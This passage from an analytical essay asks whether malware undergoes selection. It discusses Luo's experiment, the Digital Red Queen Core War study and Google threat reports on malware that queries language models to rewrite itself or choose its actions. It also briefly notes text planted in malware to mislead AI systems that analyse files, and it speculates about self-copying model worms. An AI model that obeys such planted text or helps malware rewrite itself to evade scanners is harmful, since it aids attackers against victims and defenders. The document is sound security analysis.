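What Luo calls the cleanest evidence of coevolution has a similar problem. After a disclosure in September 2026, the project replaced some of the malware's settings, and the new ones were closer to the limit of what the detector could catch. But one author built both the malware and the detector, so the change looks more like guided variation. *Whetstones* is also a single-author technical report that has not been peer reviewed, and nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment.

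Luo also concludes from the first test that blacklisting creates no selection pressure. That is true of a list that never changes and matches none of the variants. Historically, though, antivirus companies kept adding scan strings for the viruses that reached them. If an analyst had captured one of Luo's variants and added a string for it, the scanner would have removed that variant and left the others, and the covariance would no longer have been zero. The hunting defence in the second test was closer to a historical scanner in one respect, because its file sweeps looked for features specific to this malware family.

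### Digital Red Queen

In Luo's experiment, a person supplied the new variants. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model supply them. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors, written in Redcode, share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. Random mutation had made almost no progress in the version of Redcode that Ofria and colleagues tested.

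The model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a short manual for the language, an existing warrior, and an instruction to try to improve the warrior. A computer then ran the edited warrior in simulated battles. The search kept an archive of the best warrior of each behavioural type, with types defined by how many processes a warrior started and how much of the memory it used. An edited warrior entered the archive only if it beat the current holder of its type or if the type had no holder. When the researchers removed the division into types, so that all warriors competed for one place, the search did considerably worse.

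The score rewarded survival directly. In a battle between N warriors lasting T steps, each step was worth N/T points, shared equally among the warriors still running. For example, in a battle between two warriors over 1,000 steps, each step is worth 0.002 points. If one crashes after 400 steps, it finishes with 0.4 points. The other also earns 0.4 points in those 400 steps, then 1.2 in the remaining 600, for a total of 1.6.

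Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors that people had written.

| Warriors | Human-written warriors they could match |
|---|---|
| One written by the model, without selection | 1.7% beaten |
| The best of eight attempts against each opponent | 22.1% beaten |
| All the evolved warriors together | 89.1% beaten, 96.3% beaten or tied |
| One evolved warrior on its own | 27.9% beaten or tied |

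The model designed poor warriors when it worked alone. Its edits became useful when a simulation could discard the bad ones and the model could build on the rest. The success therefore depended on selection as well as on the model, but we can't say exactly how much each contributed, because the model's edits were never random. The low figure for a single evolved warrior also shows that most of the evolved warriors had specialised in beating one opponent.

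The researchers then did 96 independent runs of the search, each made up of several rounds. Each round looked for a warrior that could beat the winners of previous rounds, so the opposition kept improving. Over the rounds, the winners became better at beating human-written warriors they had never met, and one of the best beat 80% of them. There were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners when each warrior faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one. A scanner that keeps its old scan strings should have a similar effect, since a malware author can't evade it by going back to an old version.

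Winners from different runs also came to behave more alike, although this tendency was weak and appeared only in the combined results. Their code didn't become more alike, as we should expect when selection acts on function. Nothing in Core War inspects a warrior's code before letting it fight, so two warriors that did the same thing had the same score, however different they looked. Scan strings select on appearance instead, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether removal favours self-altering malware. The code comparison may also be unreliable, because the researchers used a text embedding, a numerical summary of the source code's wording, which could reflect names and comments as well as instructions.

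*Digital Red Queen* weakens Ray's argument from brittleness. A language model's changes to code aren't random, so they can overcome that brittleness even when most of them are useless.

### Malware that calls a language model

Malware authors can use an AI model before they release a program, or they can write a program that calls a model while it runs. Only the second approach could let malware keep changing on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes the first programs Google had found that call a model while running.

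PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google identified in June 2025, contained a function for rewriting its own code with Gemini, Google's language model. One version was meant to replace the whole program every hour, which would have made it a metamorphic program that relied on an online service to rewrite itself. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that PROMPTFLUX "uses Gemini to rewrite its own source code". But Google's analysts found that the developer had switched off the self-update function in the version they describe most fully. They classed the program as experimental and saw no sign that it could compromise a victim's computer.

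A person was also still choosing between versions of PROMPTFLUX. According to Axios, Google saw the author upload new versions to VirusTotal, probably to see how well they evaded detection. This was the kind of selection that Scan4You's customers had paid for, and it happened before any release.

APT28, a group working for the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, which Google calls its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. The program queried the model for short commands to collect documents and information about the computer, then ran whatever the model returned. The commands could differ between infections, and these differences affected what the program did. But PROMPTSTEAL didn't rewrite itself, and Google doesn't report any copy passing its commands to other copies. Its developers added the extra obfuscation found in newer samples.

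Most later programs were also either prototypes that did something new or working malware that used a model in a more ordinary way.

| Program | What the model contributes | Kind of change | What analysts saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program | Cryptic | Prototype, self-update switched off |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to run | Functional, not inherited | Used in live operations |
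| HONESTCUE | Code that fetches further malware | Mainly cryptic | Probable proof of concept |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Decoy code, written before release | Cryptic | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
| PROMPTSPY | Choices of what to tap on a phone | Functional, not inherited | Working code, no infection figures |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Votes on the next step | Functional, from a fixed menu | Copy with placeholder keys |

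Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that used Gemini to generate the code for its second stage but did not change its own code. Google found many slightly different samples, all submitted to VirusTotal by one user, and suspected that a single developer or a small group was testing the malware.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, with large amounts of code that does nothing towards the attack. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the AI model left comments noting that certain blocks were unused. Washburn had already scattered useless instructions through the 1260 virus in 1990, but a model can write padding that looks like ordinary software. Google doesn't report that the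 padding changed from copy to copy, or say whether it helped either program last.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program in the same report, sends a description of the phone's screen to a model and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns. CLOSEDQUORUM has four models vote on its next action. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) says researchers at the security company Cisco Talos confirmed from the program's code that the voting would work. They never watched it attack anything, because their copy had no working keys for the models. Both programs can adapt to the device they are on, but neither account describes a program that passes a new ability on to its copies.

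None of these reports describes malware that used a language model to rewrite itself while spreading from victim to victim. Luo, who had reason to stress the threat, also writes that nobody has observed self-evolving malware succeeding at scale. These cases don't show that removal has selected among a language model's edits.

Some malware contains text intended to mislead AI systems that analyse suspicious files, and this technique has spread between malware authors. Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks, and found it in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers. Virus writers had picked up polymorphism in much the same way. In either case, we can't tell from the copying alone whether the technique worked.

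### One-off programs and shared models

Some attackers now use a program once and discard it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports on a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an attack on 3 June. The script collected information about a company's network and showed several signs of having been written by a language model, including an unusually large number of fallback methods and the title "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Because the script was new, nobody could have had a scan string for it.

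A one-off script escapes scan strings but leaves no descendants, so selection among lineages has nothing to act on. The attacker's habit of asking for a fresh script each time can still last. Working habits seemed the weakest candidate for a unit of selection, but they would matter more if one-off programs were easy to produce.

Malware that calls a model over the internet is vulnerable because many copies may depend on one account. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with PROMPTFLUX, which could stop every copy from rewriting itself at once, whatever the copies looked like. Similarly, a single detection program had been able to detect unrelated viruses that shared a polymorphic engine.

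A worm that carried its own model wouldn't have this weakness. NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices* reports that researchers at Anthropic think that within months, small models may be able to copy themselves between cheap, badly secured devices. They based their estimate on one past botnet, Kimwolf, which had infected more than two million devices. They expected such a worm to take days to copy itself, and called the estimate rough. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that nobody had independently verified the work and that people using AI were the bigger threat for now.

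### Whether a model's edits are authored

If an attacker requests a script from a model, checks it and uses it, the script can reasonably count as authored variation. This holds even though the attacker may not understand every line, since novices who adapted published viruses in 1990 often didn't either. The same goes for CANFAIL's decoy code, which somebody apparently asked for and then released.

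A program that requests its own changes after release, as PROMPTFLUX was designed to do, is the harder case. Its author would never see most of the versions. That was also true of repacking, which counts as authored variation because the operators set it up. But a packer applies a known procedure that doesn't change the malware's behaviour, while a language model may return code that its user didn't foresee, including code that behaves differently or doesn't work. If a model added an ability that nobody had requested, it would be odd to credit the author with it.

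Calling the change accidental would be just as odd, because the model is told to make the program harder to detect and has learned from a great deal of code that people wrote, so its edits are biased towards code that works. The closest match is guided variation, in which a person chooses the direction in advance and a machine makes the changes. The guidance may be poor, since a program on a victim's computer usually gets no report on why a scanner removed other versions of it. A model asked for a new disguise then has to rely on general knowledge about scanners, which may be out of date.

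Such a program could meet Lewontin's conditions more fully than a polymorphic virus, because it would build each new version from the last one rather than from an unchanging body. Changes could therefore accumulate, and copies with better changes could leave more descendants. Frequent rewriting works against this selection, because a disguise that happens to succeed lasts only until the next rewrite.

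Mistakes would accumulate too. Suppose 99% of rewrites work and a broken version can't repair itself. After a week of 168 hourly rewrites, only about 18% of the copies would still work (0.99^168 ≈ 0.18). If 99.9% of rewrites worked, about 85% of the copies would. An author could avoid much of this loss by rewriting less often or testing each version first, but testing on the infected machine would make the malware larger and easier to notice. Self-alteration was a handicap in Sperl's first long run for a similar reason.

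In the Price equation, a model's rewrites belong in the term for change within lineages, along with programmers' rewrites and copying errors. That term could become very large if rewriting becomes reliable and takes few resources, even if selection doesn't increase. Selection would matter more if the rewrites were unreliable, as they were in Core War, and if antivirus software removed the bad ones more often than the good ones.

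It may also become harder to tell who or what made a change. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye, who takes malware apart for the security company HUMAN, says she hasn't knowingly analysed an entirely AI-written program in her current job. She looks for tidy comments, uniform logging messages and emojis as signs of AI authorship, but compiling a program removes the comments. When she finds an unusual method of disguise in compiled code, she often can't tell whether a person or a model devised it.
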